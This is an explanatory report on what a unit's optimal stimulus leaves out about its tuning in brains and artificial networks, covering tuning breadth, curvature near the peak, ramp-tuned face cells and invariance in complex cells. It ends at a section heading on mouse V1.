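# What a Unit's Optimal Stimulus Leaves Out About Its Tuning and Its Role in Coding

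## What an optimal stimulus is, and how much one maximum can tell

The optimal stimulus of a neuron, also called its "preferred stimulus" or "most exciting input", is the stimulus that makes it fire most. Neuroscientists have long used it as shorthand for what a sensory neuron does. They call a cell in the visual cortex "vertical" if it responds most to vertical bars, and they describe a cell in the auditory system by its best frequency. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have adopted this practice, and often describe part of an image classifier by the picture that activates it most. In this report, a *unit* is a single neuron in a brain, or a single neuron, channel or learned feature in an artificial network.

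Labeling a unit by its optimal stimulus is convenient but leaves out much of its tuning. A unit responds in some way to every stimulus it receives, and most of those stimuli look nothing like the optimal one. The optimum alone does not show how quickly the response falls as the stimulus changes, which changes have no effect on the response, or which stimuli suppress it.

### Response functions, tuning curves and noise

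A unit's response function, f(x), completely describes its average behaviour by assigning an average response to every possible stimulus. Here x lists the stimulus's parameters, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image. A neuron's response is usually a firing rate in spikes per second, while an artificial unit's is an activation, a number that the network computes.

Nobody can plot f over all images, so experimenters vary one property and hold the others fixed. A tuning curve plots the average response against that property, such as orientation. According to *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006), researchers usually treat the stimuli at the peak as the most important ones for the neuron, and they label whole columns of visual cortex by the orientation that evokes the most activity. Many tuning curves have a single peak with a sloping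 flank on either side. *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations* (Salinas, 2006) notes that others rise or fall steadily across the whole range. The "optimal stimulus" of a steadily rising curve is the highest value the experimenter tried.

For neurons, the baseline and the noise also matter. The baseline is the firing rate when the animal faces only a blank screen or silence. The noise is the variation in the number of spikes that the same stimulus evokes on different trials. A common simple model treats the counts as Poisson, so their variance equals their mean, and a neuron that averages 50 spikes in a second has a standard deviation of about 7. Some of this variation arises inside the neuron, and some, as Butts and Goldman observe, comes from aspects of the stimulus that the plotted parameter leaves out.

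The standard examples come from the primary visual cortex, or V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex. Experimenters often probe it with gratings, patterns of parallel light and dark bars. The phase of a grating is the position of its bars. A simple cell responds to a grating of the right orientation only when the light and dark bars fall in the right places. A complex cell also responds only to the right orientation, but it responds about equally at every phase. The energy model reproduces this behaviour by adding the squared outputs of two filters.

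### Four units with the same optimal stimulus

Four hypothetical units illustrate what an optimal stimulus leaves out about tuning. When contrast and bar width are fixed, each unit's strongest response is 50 spikes per second, to a vertical grating.

Unit A has a Gaussian tuning curve for orientation with a standard deviation of 20 degrees and a baseline of zero. Like a simple cell, it responds less as the phase shifts from its preferred value. The response falls with the cosine of the shift and reaches zero at a quarter of a cycle. Unit B is the same except that its standard deviation is 30 degrees. Unit C has the same orientation curve as A, but its response does not depend on phase, like that of a complex cell. Unit D has a baseline of 20 spikes per second. Its orientation curve is a Gaussian as wide as A's added to a constant 5 spikes per second, and its response falls to that level for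 a horizontal grating.

| Unit | Blank screen | Vertical | 20° away | 40° away | Horizontal | Does phase matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50 | 30 | 7 | 0 | yes |
| B | 0 | 50 | 40 | 21 | 1 | yes |
| C | 0 | 50 | 30 | 7 | 0 | no |
| D | 20 | 50 | 32 | 11 | 5 | yes |

(Spikes per second, rounded, at the best phase.)

All four units have the same optimal stimulus and the same peak rate, but they respond differently to other stimuli. When a grating is 40 degrees from vertical, B responds three times as strongly as A, and D's firing falls to about half its rate during a blank screen.

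### How researchers find optimal stimuli

The oldest way to find an optimal stimulus is to try stimuli by hand. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat patterns on a screen while recording from its visual cortex, and found a neuron that fired strongly to a bar of light at certain positions and orientations. The method works when the experimenter guesses the right family of stimuli, but it cannot be exhaustive, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels with ten brightness levels allows 10²⁵⁶ images.

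Screening uses a large collection of images instead of a guess. The experimenter presents the images and keeps those that evoke the strongest responses, or the weakest. The image with the lowest response is the least activating stimulus. The best image in the collection may fall short of the best possible image. It can also be hard to interpret. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) mentions that a photograph contains many features and that it is often unclear which of them drives the unit.

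In an artificial network, an optimal stimulus can be sought more directly, by gradient ascent. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes the usual method. The search starts from a random image, computes how the unit's activation would change if each pixel were slightly brighter, adjusts every pixel a little in the direction that increases activation, and repeats. In symbols, the image x becomes x + η ∂f/∂x, where f is the unit's activation and η sets the step size. The search can stop at a local maximum, an image that activates the unit more than similar images do but less than some very different image would. Without constraints, it also tends to produce fine-grained noise that looks like no natural image, so researchers add penalties or restrict the form of the image. Those additions change the set of images within which the result is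 optimal.

Experimenters cannot obtain such a gradient from a brain, so one option is to search without it. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, combined an image-generating network with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the images that evoke the strongest responses, recombines and mutates them, and tests the new images. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran two similar searches on the same macaque neurons, one using a generator of textures and the other a generator of photograph-like objects. At one site in posterior inferotemporal cortex, a later stage of vision than V1, the texture search ended at a brown curved surface and the object search at a bird-like creature on grass. The two sets of final images evoked statistically indistinguishable firing rates. They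 shared a curved edge, which suggests a common local cause, but an experimenter who ran only one search would have reported a very different optimal stimulus depending on which generator they used.

The other answer is to build a model of the neuron and use gradient ascent on the model to find the stimulus. A digital twin is a neural network trained to predict recorded neurons' responses, which lets researchers test stimuli the animal never saw. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, showed mice 5,000 natural images while recording from more than 2,000 V1 neurons in each animal. Overnight they trained a network on the responses and used it to make an image for each of 150 neurons per mouse. On the following days they showed these images, matched for brightness and contrast, to the same neurons. Many of the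 images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, where textbook accounts of V1 would predict a Gabor patch, a small grating that fades out towards its edges. In the mouse used for the comparison, 131 of 150 neurons responded more strongly to the synthetic image than to their best Gabor patch, 93 of them significantly so. A modest screen of 5,000 new natural images, cropped like the synthetic ones, came fairly close to matching them. The synthetic image drove a stronger response than the best natural image in 114 of the 150 neurons, but the difference was significant in only 52.

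Digital twins have since grown much larger. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded from about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice and trained a shared model on a subset of the data. On one large set of recordings, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was between 0.58 and 0.76, on a scale where a perfect model would score 1. A training objective that assumes Poisson noise gave predictions 9.6% better than one that minimises squared error. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the neural code speak*, used digital twins of 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4, a mid-level visual area, to screen 1.2 million photographs, more than any animal could be shown. They kept the 15 most and 15 least activating photographs for each neuron.

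These numbers are predictions, and their reliability can differ between the top and the bottom of a neuron's range. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) reports that its models were equally accurate at high and low activity only for neurons that do not fire sparsely. A twin also does not explain how the circuit works. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) treats twins as "response oracles", distinct from mechanistic models of cortex, and *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) concludes that the mouse model it analyzes is only a "partial digital twin" in its dynamics. An oracle is enough for mapping a response function if its predictions are accurate.

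### One maximum, unlimited functions

All these methods look for the same mathematical object. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, write it as x* = argmax f(x) over x in X, where f(x) is the unit's response to stimulus x, X is the set of allowed stimuli, and *argmax* means the input at which a function is largest. If the search succeeded, no stimulus in X drives the unit harder than x*. But this only limits how large the other responses can be, and infinitely many different functions have the same maximum at the same point.

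Also knowing which stimulus gives the smallest response doesn't help much. A and B have the same optimal stimulus and the same peak rate, and both respond least to a horizontal grating, where their rates differ by less than one spike per second. At 40 degrees, however, their rates differ by 14 spikes per second.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved a version of this observation for artificial units in *Don't trust your eyes*. They supposed that an investigator knows a unit's most and least activating inputs and the exact response to each, and wants to predict its response to any other input. The investigator can always guess the midpoint of the range. For a unit that runs from 0 to 50, a guess of 25 is never wrong by more than 25. They proved that no strategy can guarantee a smaller worst-case error if the investigator knows nothing else except that the unit belongs to a neural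 network. For any strategy, there is a network unit with the same two extreme inputs and responses for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range at some input. This remains true if the investigator knows that the function is monotonic or consists of flat pieces joined together. Accurate prediction can be guaranteed only for very restricted functions, namely constant ones and straight lines in a single variable. For neural networks in general, the investigator cannot even be sure whether a response lies nearer the top or the bottom of the range. Knowing a limit on how steeply the function can change helps with this weaker question, but only if the limit is tight.

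This is a worst-case result, and real units are not selected to be hard to predict. Someone who learns that a V1 neuron responds best to vertical gratings can reasonably guess that it responds fairly well at 5 degrees from vertical and poorly at 80. The guess will usually be good, but it relies mostly on decades of tuning curves from other neurons and very little on this neuron's maximum. If an experimenter already knows that a unit's orientation tuning curve is Gaussian with a baseline of zero, the peak and width determine the whole curve. Without that knowledge, the peak determines only one point on it. In *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, Berkes and Wiskott (2006) similarly call a characterisation by the optimal stimulus "at least incomplete", partly because the optimum may be an unusual input that the unit rarely receives, but they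 add that optimal stimuli "remain extremely informative in practice".

### The shape of the response near the peak

Close to the optimum, a little calculus shows exactly what is missing. Let d be a small change to the stimulus. For a smooth response function,

f(x* + d) ≈ f(x*) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd,

where g is the gradient, the list of slopes in each direction, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature. If x* is an interior maximum, meaning that stimuli on every side of it are allowed, then g must be zero. Otherwise a small step along g would raise the response, and x* would not be the maximum. What remains is

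f(x* + d) ≈ f(x*) + ½ dᵀHd.

Near the peak, then, how the response changes depends on H, which can't be determined from the optimal stimulus alone. Small changes to the stimulus greatly reduce the unit's response in a direction with strong negative curvature, but even fairly large changes barely reduce it in a direction with curvature near zero.

For orientation, the curvature at the peak is −0.125 spikes per second per square degree for A and −0.056 for B. A's response falls by 5 spikes per second about 9 degrees from vertical, and B's falls by the same amount about 14 degrees from vertical. A and C have the same curvature for orientation, but a phase shift of a twelfth of a cycle lowers A from 50 to 43 spikes per second and leaves C at 50. DiMattina and Zhang would call C's case a ridge, a continuous line of equally good stimuli. They also describe a saddle, where a stimulus is the best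 along one dimension and the worst along another. An experimenter who varied only the first dimension would see an ordinary peaked tuning curve and mistake the saddle for an optimum.

The flat top also makes the peak hard to locate in an experiment. Five degrees from vertical, A still fires at 48.5 spikes per second. With Poisson noise, an experimenter would need roughly 170 one-second presentations of each grating before the difference of 1.5 spikes reached twice its standard error. At the peak, the slope is zero, and so is Fisher information, which measures how precisely a noisy response can distinguish a stimulus from its close neighbours.

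When x is a list of pixel values, an interior maximum may not exist. Many sensory neurons respond more as contrast rises, so the search ends at the limit of what the equipment can display. DiMattina and Zhang describe a theorem about this for a class of layered networks. If every neuron's output increases with its input, the number of neurons never grows from one layer to the next, and the connections are not degenerate, then the gradient never vanishes, so the optimum must lie on the boundary of the allowed set. Searches therefore need a constraint. Often the stimulus's energy, the sum of its squared pixel values measured from the mean, is held fixed, so the allowed images form the surface of a sphere.

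Berkes and Wiskott worked out what happens to the calculus on that sphere. At the optimum the full gradient is generally not zero, but it points straight out of the sphere, towards the same picture at higher contrast. Along the surface the slope is zero. With contrast held fixed in this way, then, the response is still flat to first order in every direction that the constraint allows, and curvature again decides which changes matter. Along a direction w of unit length it equals

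wᵀHw − (gᵀx*)/r²,

where r is the sphere's radius. The second term appears because a path on the sphere bends back towards the centre and so gives up some of the outward gradient. It is the same for every w, so H alone ranks the directions from most to least tolerant.

They applied this to model units that resemble complex cells. For one of them, the most tolerant direction amounted to a shift of phase, and moving 90 degrees around the sphere along it left 99.6% of the maximal response. Another direction changed the orientation, and the response dropped below 80% of the maximum after 55 degrees. (These angles measure distance along the sphere and are not angles of the grating.)

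The optimal stimulus depends on the constraint. A larger grating must have lower contrast if its total energy is fixed, but not if its contrast is fixed, so the two constraints can yield optimal stimuli of different sizes. The optimum can also change with the energy level. In Berkes and Wiskott's units, which combine a linear and a quadratic term, the linear term determines the optimum at low energy and the quadratic term at high energy. Limits on individual pixels reintroduce first-order effects. If a pixel is at full brightness in the optimal stimulus, dimming it can reduce the response in direct proportion to the change.

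Wang and Ponce measured such slopes and curvatures in macaque visual neurons. After an evolutionary search finished, they moved away from its final image along 10 to 20 perpendicular directions in the object generator's space and recorded the firing rate at each step. Where the search had raised firing strongly, 342 of 660 directions changed the response significantly. Of those curves, 52% were bell-shaped, as expected around a peak, and 12% were ramps. Where the search had been less successful, only 103 of 436 directions had a significant effect, and ramps outnumbered bell-shaped curves, 36% to 25%, which suggests that those searches had stopped partway up a slope. Even in the successful cases, nearly half of the directions had no detectable effect. The neurons may be truly invariant to some of these directions, while the effects of others may be too weak to detect through the noise.

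Curvature describes a unit's tuning only near the peak. For A, the quadratic formula is nearly exact at 10 degrees from vertical, but at 30 degrees it predicts −6 spikes per second when the true rate is 16. A horizontal grating has no effect on A but cuts D's firing to a quarter of its baseline. Measurements close to the peak would miss this difference and make the two units look nearly identical, because D's curvature for orientation, −0.1125, is within 10 percent of A's.

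## Tuning breadth: how fast the response falls away from the peak

Units A and B have the same peak, but B's response falls away more slowly as the grating turns. At 40 degrees from vertical, B fires at about 21 spikes per second and A at about 7. The two curves differ only in the standard deviation of the Gaussian. Real tuning curves are often less regular, so researchers summarise breadth in several ways, which can rank the same units differently.

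### How researchers measure breadth

The half-width at half-height is the distance from the optimum at which the response has dropped halfway to its floor. For a Gaussian it equals 1.18 standard deviations, or 23.5 degrees for A and 35.3 for B. It depends only on where the curve crosses one level, so it doesn't measure how the response falls off further out. The standard deviation of a fitted Gaussian depends on all the data points, but it means little if the curve isn't Gaussian.

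Circular variance takes in the whole curve. Picture each tested orientation θ as an arrow whose length is the response R and whose direction is 2θ. (The doubling is there because a grating turned by 180 degrees has the same orientation again.) Add the arrows end to end and compare the length of the result with the total length of the arrows:

V = 1 − |Σ R e^(2iθ)| / Σ |R|.

A unit that responds to only one orientation has a circular variance (V) of 0. If a unit responds equally to all orientations, the response vectors cancel and V is 1. Many papers report 1 − V instead and call it an orientation selectivity index.

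| Unit | Standard deviation of the Gaussian | Half-width at half-height | Circular variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20° | 23.5° | 0.22 |
| B | 30° | 35.3° | 0.42 |
| D | 20° | 23.5° | 0.44 |

D is exactly as narrow as A by half-width but slightly broader than B by circular variance. Both values are correct, because D has the same narrow bell as A but also fires at least 5 spikes per second at every orientation, and those spikes count towards circular variance but not half-width.

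Measured breadth also depends on how the experimenter treats the baseline. D's circular variance is 0.44 with raw firing rates, about 0.31 after subtracting the blank-screen rate of 20, and 0.22 after subtracting the weakest response. Its half-width changes from 23.5 to 18 degrees if "half-height" means halfway between the peak and the blank-screen rate. Published values are comparable only when the studies treated the baseline the same way.

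*Origin and Function of Tuning Diversity in Macaque Visual Cortex* (Goris, Simoncelli and Movshon, 2015) gives a formula that converts V into half-width for tuning curves shaped like a cosine raised to a power. The half-width is arccos(0.5^k), where k = V/(2 − 2V). For A the formula gives about 25 degrees, close to the true value. For D's raw rates it gives about 40 degrees, which is far too wide, because D's curve is a narrow peak on a raised baseline and no power of a cosine has that shape. Goris and colleagues subtract the weakest response before applying the formula, which removes the error for a unit like D.

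### Narrow and broad neurons in the visual cortex

Breadth varies widely between real neurons. Goris and colleagues recorded from 326 cells in V1 and 160 in V2, the next visual area, in six anaesthetised macaques. They showed each cell gratings drifting in different directions and computed its selectivity index after subtracting the baseline. The values were spread between 0 and 1 in both areas, for both simple and complex cells. Three example V1 neurons scored 0.28, 0.55 and 0.94.

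A single grating is an unusual stimulus, however. An object's edge has one orientation, but a corner or an isolated bright spot contains many. Goris and colleagues therefore also tested 80 of the cells with mixtures of nine overlaid gratings, whose orientations were 20 degrees apart. Contrast was highest for the central grating and fell off on either side. The narrowest mixture was practically a single grating, and the widest had a spread of 55 degrees.

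Two V1 neurons had almost identical tuning for single gratings, with indices of 0.94 and 0.95. One responded selectively to every high-contrast mixture, though less strongly to the wider ones. The other responded only when the spread was 20 degrees or less. When the contrast of a single grating was cut to a third, the first neuron's responses scaled down and the second neuron stopped responding. Complete orientation curves for both cells, measured at high contrast, would not have shown these differences.

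The fitted model passes the image through an oriented filter, adds or subtracts an input that does not depend on orientation, and raises the result to a power. The first neuron's filter was already narrow, with an index of 0.86. The second neuron's filter was broad, at 0.47, but strong untuned suppression and a steeper power sharpened its output. The two neurons therefore had the same tuning breadth for different reasons, which could be seen only in their responses to the mixtures. Across the population, the model accounted for 86% of the variation in selectivity in V1 and 55% in V2, and differences between the filters contributed most.

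Goris and colleagues then estimated how much each cell contributes to telling orientations apart. They computed Fisher information as h′²/h, where h is the cell's tuning curve and h′ is its slope. They averaged this over orientations and divided it by the number of such cells needed to cover all orientations. For single gratings, the more selective cells carried more information (r = 0.41). For the widest mixtures, the relationship reversed (r = −0.30).

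These correlations are modest, with selectivity accounting for about 17% of the variance in the first case and 9% in the second. The reversal is also partly due to dividing by cell count. For wide mixtures, populations of narrow and broad cells carry similar total information, but the narrow population needs more cells to cover every orientation. Broad cells are therefore more efficient for such stimuli when neurons are scarce, which is a weaker claim than that each broad cell resolves mixtures more finely.

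To see whether a mix of widths helps, the same researchers simulated four populations of 45 neurons with the same average number of spikes. One had only narrow cells, one only medium, one only broad, and the fourth had 15 of each. The task was to distinguish a small image patch from the most similar of about 10,000 others. The narrow population did best on gratings. On random noise, the broad population beat the narrow one, and the mixed population roughly matched the best uniform one. On patches of natural photographs, the mixed population beat all three uniform ones.

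Unlike real neurons, the simulated neurons were independent of one another. The absolute scores depended on the choice of parameters, though according to Goris and colleagues the ranking did not. The simulation gives a reasonable account of why the visual cortex might keep such varied tuning widths, but it doesn't show that every visual area needs them. Goris and colleagues point out that selectivity for direction of motion is remarkably uniform in area MT.

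### Sharpness around synthesised peaks

Experimenters chose orientation in advance as a dimension to measure. Neurons beyond V1 often prefer shapes that have no natural list of parameters, so it is hard to choose an axis along which to measure their tuning breadth. In *Tuning Landscapes of the Ventral Stream*, Wang and Ponce (2022) used the neurons' responses to choose the starting point. The ventral stream is the chain of areas that runs from V1 through V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT) and supports object recognition.

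Wang's doctoral thesis, *Charting the Landscape of Ventral Stream Neural Code on Generative Image Manifolds* (2023), describes the procedure in full. The researchers implanted electrodes at the V1/V2 border, in V4 and in posterior IT of two macaques. An image generator turned codes, each a list of 4,096 numbers, into pictures, and an evolutionary search adjusted the codes until a recording site's firing stopped rising. A site could be one neuron or, more often, a small cluster. The researchers then found the three directions along which the codes had varied most during the search and drew a sphere in the space they define. On the half of the sphere centred on the final image, they placed a grid of 101 distinct pictures and recorded the response to each.

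Most of the resulting maps were smooth hills. Wang fitted them with a Kent function, the equivalent of a two-dimensional Gaussian on the surface of a sphere. For a round peak it reduces to

f(θ) = A exp(κ cos θ) + b,

where θ is the angle from the peak and a larger κ means a sharper hill. The median fit explained 72% of the variance, and noise limited any fit to about 88%. Peaks became sharper from V1 to IT, and two measures of width that assume no particular shape gave the same ordering.

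| Area | Mean κ | Angle at which a round peak of that κ falls to half its height above b | Generations for the search to converge | Response gain with 50 search dimensions, relative to 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1/V2 | 0.72 | 88° | 12 | 1.01 |
| V4 | 1.82 | 52° | 21 | 0.84 |
| IT | 3.19 | 39° | 29 | 0.71 |

(The angles measure distance around the sphere of codes and are not angles of orientation.)

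Clusters have broader peaks than single neurons, so the absolute values probably overstate how broadly individual cells are tuned. The V1 maps were also noisier and fitted the function less well. But the trend looks solid, since Wang also found it in units of several artificial image classifiers, which have no noise or clustering. In one, VGG-16, κ rose steadily with depth across 568 units.

IT neurons may tolerate less change than V1 neurons along each feature they respond to, or they may depend on more dimensions at once. The last column of the table suggests the second possibility. Restricting the search to 50 randomly chosen dimensions did not reduce the gain at V1 sites, but it reduced the gain at IT sites by almost a third.

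Wang simulated a unit with Gaussian tuning of width σ along D of the 4,096 dimensions and no tuning along the rest. On average, a step in a random direction has a fraction D/4096 of its squared length in the tuned dimensions, so the unit's apparent width in that direction is about σ√(4096/D). Quadrupling D therefore halves the apparent width, even though σ stays the same. In the simulations, a larger D reproduced all three trends in the table, possibly with some change in σ as well. Wang and Ponce infer that neurons in higher visual areas have more intrinsic feature dimensions. A measured width thus depends on both the number of tuned dimensions and how steeply the response falls along them.

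Within these two-dimensional sections the hills were fairly round, as if the response depended mainly on distance from the peak and little on direction. But the roundness might not hold if more directions were probed, as Wang acknowledges in the thesis.

The choice of stimuli also affects measured breadth. Wang set the peak of each response curve to 1 and used the area under the curve to compare widths, with all stimuli placed on the same scale of visual dissimilarity, based on human judgments. The area averaged 0.37 for generated images and 0.15 for Gabor patches. Wang concludes that tuning curves from simple stimuli can underestimate both a neuron's range of firing and its breadth. The underestimate of firing range is clear, since the best generated images drove sites at 229 spikes per second on average, compared with 161 for the best Gabor patches. The underestimate of breadth is less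 clear. Two random Gabor patches differed by 0.16 on the dissimilarity scale and two generated images by 0.47, so the Gabor curves had much less distance over which to extend, which probably explains some of their apparent narrowness.

### Units with no peak inside the tested range

Every measure so far assumes that the response falls again past an optimum, but for some neurons it does not, at least within the range tested. Well-studied examples come from the macaque face patches, regions of the temporal lobe where most cells respond selectively to faces.

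Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009), in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, studied one of these regions, the middle face patch, using cartoon faces with 19 adjustable features, such as the distance between the eyes. Each feature ran from −5 to +5, with 0 as the average and the ends as extremes, according to *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing areas*, which reuses the design. To get a tuning curve for one feature, Freiwald and colleagues varied all 19 at random and averaged the responses to all cartoons with the same value of that feature. The curves were most often ramps, on which the firing rate rose or fell steadily with the feature, so each value had its own rate.

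Half-width is useless for a ramp, a response that rises in a straight line. The halfway point is always the middle of the tested range, whatever the slope, so doubling the range would double the half-width. The slope, in spikes per second per unit of the feature, describes a unit with this response much better.

Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, extended the finding from single features to whole faces. They used a face space with 50 dimensions, about half of which, The Scientist's *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces* reports, described appearance. The others described shape, meaning the positions of landmarks such as the eyes and mouth. Fierce Electronics' *Researchers Crack the Brain's Facial-Recognition Code* gives the size of the experiment as 2,000 faces, 205 neurons and two monkeys. Each cell's firing rate was proportional to a face's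 position along a single axis through the space. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* writes this as

r = c · f + c₀,

where f lists the face's features, c holds the cell's weight for each feature, and c₀ is a constant. Changes at right angles to c have no effect. The paper's own highlights, which MindBlog's *Cracking the brain's code for facial identity* (2017) reproduces, accordingly describe the tuning in those directions as "flat".

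A linear unit like this has no optimal face until the experimenter limits which faces are allowed. If the response to two features is 3f₁ + f₂ and each feature can range from −5 to +5, the best face has both at +5. If the experimenter instead allows any face within a distance of 5 from the average, the best face is at about 4.7 and 1.6. Doubling the range moves the best face twice as far from the average. The unit's weights are the same in every case. The first optimum is also misleading because it gives both features equal prominence, although f₁ has three times the weight of f₂.

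Such a ramp could be one side of a distant peak, since Wang found ramp-shaped maps at sites whose preferred image lay elsewhere. If the peak were a round Gaussian, the response would also fall as faces varied at right angles to the ramp, but Chang and Tsao's cells were flat in those directions. A very broad peak centred far outside the range of tested faces would still fit, and no experiment within that range could exclude it. The animal would probably never encounter a face that extreme, however, so the peak would be of little use for describing the cell.

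The axis holds only for certain stimuli and times. According to *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, the axis that best describes a face cell's responses to faces is uncorrelated with the axis for other objects. When a face is shown, the cell's axis at first matches the object axis, then switches about 100 milliseconds after the picture appears. Averaging over the whole response would blend the two axes.

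In a commentary on Chang and Tsao's paper, Rossion and Taubert (2017) reject the claim that it "cracked the code" of face recognition. They point out that researchers had long known that these neurons' firing varies from face to face, and that hardly anyone had seriously proposed a separate neuron for each face. Their criticism mainly concerns what the result explains about recognition, and it doesn't undermine the finding that the neurons' tuning is ramp-shaped.

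### Why some networks cannot have an interior peak

Linear units are the simplest case of a more general result. In 2008 DiMattina and Zhang proved the boundary theorem for layered networks, and they later illustrated it with a small example. Two receptors measure the stimulus values x₁ and x₂. Each of two interneurons takes its own weighted sum of the receptor signals and passes it through an increasing gain function g. An output neuron combines the interneurons' signals in the same way.

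By the chain rule, the gradient of the output with respect to the stimulus is

∇f = s · Wᵀ(v₁s₁, v₂s₂),

where s, s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the three gain functions, v₁ and v₂ are the output neuron's weights, and W is the table of weights from receptors to interneurons. Because g always increases, the slopes are positive. The vector in brackets can then be zero only if the output neuron ignores both interneurons. Multiplying it by Wᵀ can give zero only if one interneuron's weights are a multiple of the other's, so that both respond to the same mixture of receptor signals. If neither is the case, the gradient is never zero and there is no interior peak.

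The argument fails if a layer has more neurons than the one before it. Suppose a single receptor feeds two interneurons with an S-shaped gain function g, and the output is g(x + 1) − g(x − 1). Each interneuron's response rises with x, but the difference between them peaks at x = 0. V1 has many more neurons than the part of the thalamus that feeds it, so the theorem does not guarantee that a V1 neuron's optimum lies on the boundary. Even without such an expansion, gain functions that cut off or saturate break the strict form of the argument. They allow plateaus, where the gradient is zero, but no isolated peak from which every small step lowers the response.

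Bell-shaped orientation curves are compatible with the theorem even where its assumptions hold. The theorem concerns the full space of receptor signals, but an orientation curve at fixed contrast follows only one path through that space. The response can peak partway along this path even if it has no peak in the full space. The hills in Wang's maps are similar, because the maps held the length of the code fixed, and a longer code mainly raises the picture's contrast. The maps therefore show how the response falls as the pattern changes, but not whether more contrast would have raised it further.

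## Invariance: different stimuli that drive a unit equally well

Units A and C share an optimal stimulus, but only C responds equally well to a grating at any phase. An invariance is a change to the stimulus that leaves the response nearly the same. A unit with an invariance has many optimal or nearly optimal stimuli, and a search that returns a single image doesn't reveal the others.

### Why simple and complex cells yield the same picture

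Simulations of simple cells usually start from one filter, a template shaped like a Gabor patch. *Characterisation of nonlinear receptive fields of visual neurons by convolutional neural network* writes the response to an image s, leaving noise aside, as

r = max(s · f₁, 0),

where s · f₁ means multiplying the image and the filter pixel by pixel and adding up the products. Negative sums become zero because a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. The energy model of a complex cell adds a second filter, f₂, with the same position, orientation and bar width as f₁ but with its bars shifted by a quarter of a cycle. The response is

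r = (s · f₁)² + (s · f₂)².

When both cells receive a grating of the right orientation and bar width at phase φ, the outputs of filters f₁ and f₂ are a cos φ and a sin φ, where a grows with contrast. The simple cell's response is a cos φ, which is 87% of its maximum at 30 degrees of phase and zero at 90. The complex cell's response is a² cos²φ + a² sin²φ, which equals a² at every phase. At 30 degrees, f₁ supplies three quarters of that total and f₂ supplies one quarter. Some versions of the model take the square root of the sum, which changes how the response grows with contrast, but the response still doesn't depend on phase.

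With contrast fixed, the simple cell has exactly one optimal image, a copy of f₁. For the complex cell, f₁, f₂ and every mixture f₁ cos φ + f₂ sin φ are equally good. These mixtures form a circle in the space of images, and the random starting image determines where on the circle gradient ascent stops. The result for either cell is a single Gabor patch, which does not show that the complex cell would respond equally well to any other phase.

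Blending also cannot be used to find the images that drive a complex cell well. Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Invariance Manifolds of Visual Sensory Neurons*, point out that the midpoint between two Gabor patches of opposite phase is a flat grey image, which hardly drives the cell. A path between the two patches that keeps the response high has to follow the circle of phases.

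Real complex cells are less regular. *Construction of Direction Selectivity through Local Energy Computations in Primary Visual Cortex* treats the pair of filters as probably a compact description of a much larger pool of filters with similar orientations. Hubel and Wiesel had proposed that a complex cell pools many simple cells with different preferred phases. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, simulated such a cell with slightly irregular weights. It responded at more than 80% of its maximum at every phase, but one phase was the best. When they repeated the search from new random images without rewarding diversity, four of the six resulting images were the same best one, which made the complex cell look like a simple cell.

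### Synthesising a varied set of strong stimuli

Cadena and colleagues therefore optimised a whole batch of images at once. The batch starts as white noise, and gradient ascent adjusts all the images together to increase

L = Σ f(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The first term is the unit's total activation. The second favours images that are likely to occur in nature, according to a separate model. The third is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, so the search pushes that pair apart. The weight λ sets the trade-off between activation and variety, with larger values favouring variety. Cadena and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the largest λ at which the average activation stayed above a threshold of 80% of the maximum for the simulated complex cell and 90% for units in trained networks.

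The method uses the smallest distance between images because a large average distance does not guarantee that the batch covers the circle. Three images at one phase and three at the opposite phase have the same average squared distance as six images spaced evenly around the circle, but their smallest distance is zero because each group consists of copies. On the simulated complex cell, the method spread the images evenly over all phases when λ was well chosen. When λ was too large, it began to produce images that drove the cell poorly.

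Applied to VGG-19, an image classifier, the method found much more invariance in the early and middle layers than repeated searches had. In one layer with 256 units, the smallest distance within a batch grew at least twofold, and for some units up to a hundredfold, while activation fell by no more than 10%. Units in a copy of the network with random weights were substantially less invariant, so training had produced most of the effect. One unit responded to a dark grid regardless of the position and orientation of its lines. Another responded only when a circular shape appeared in the lower half of its field, but the circle's size and colour could vary.

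To measure tolerance to shifts, Cadena and colleagues optimised a texture twice as large as the unit's receptive field so that every crop from it would drive the unit. This worked for the grid unit, but no such texture existed for the circle unit. ResNet-50, trained on the same photographs and about as accurate, had almost no units in its early layers that tolerated shifts in this way. Images that only maximised activation would not have revealed this difference between the networks.

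### Varied exciting inputs in mouse V1

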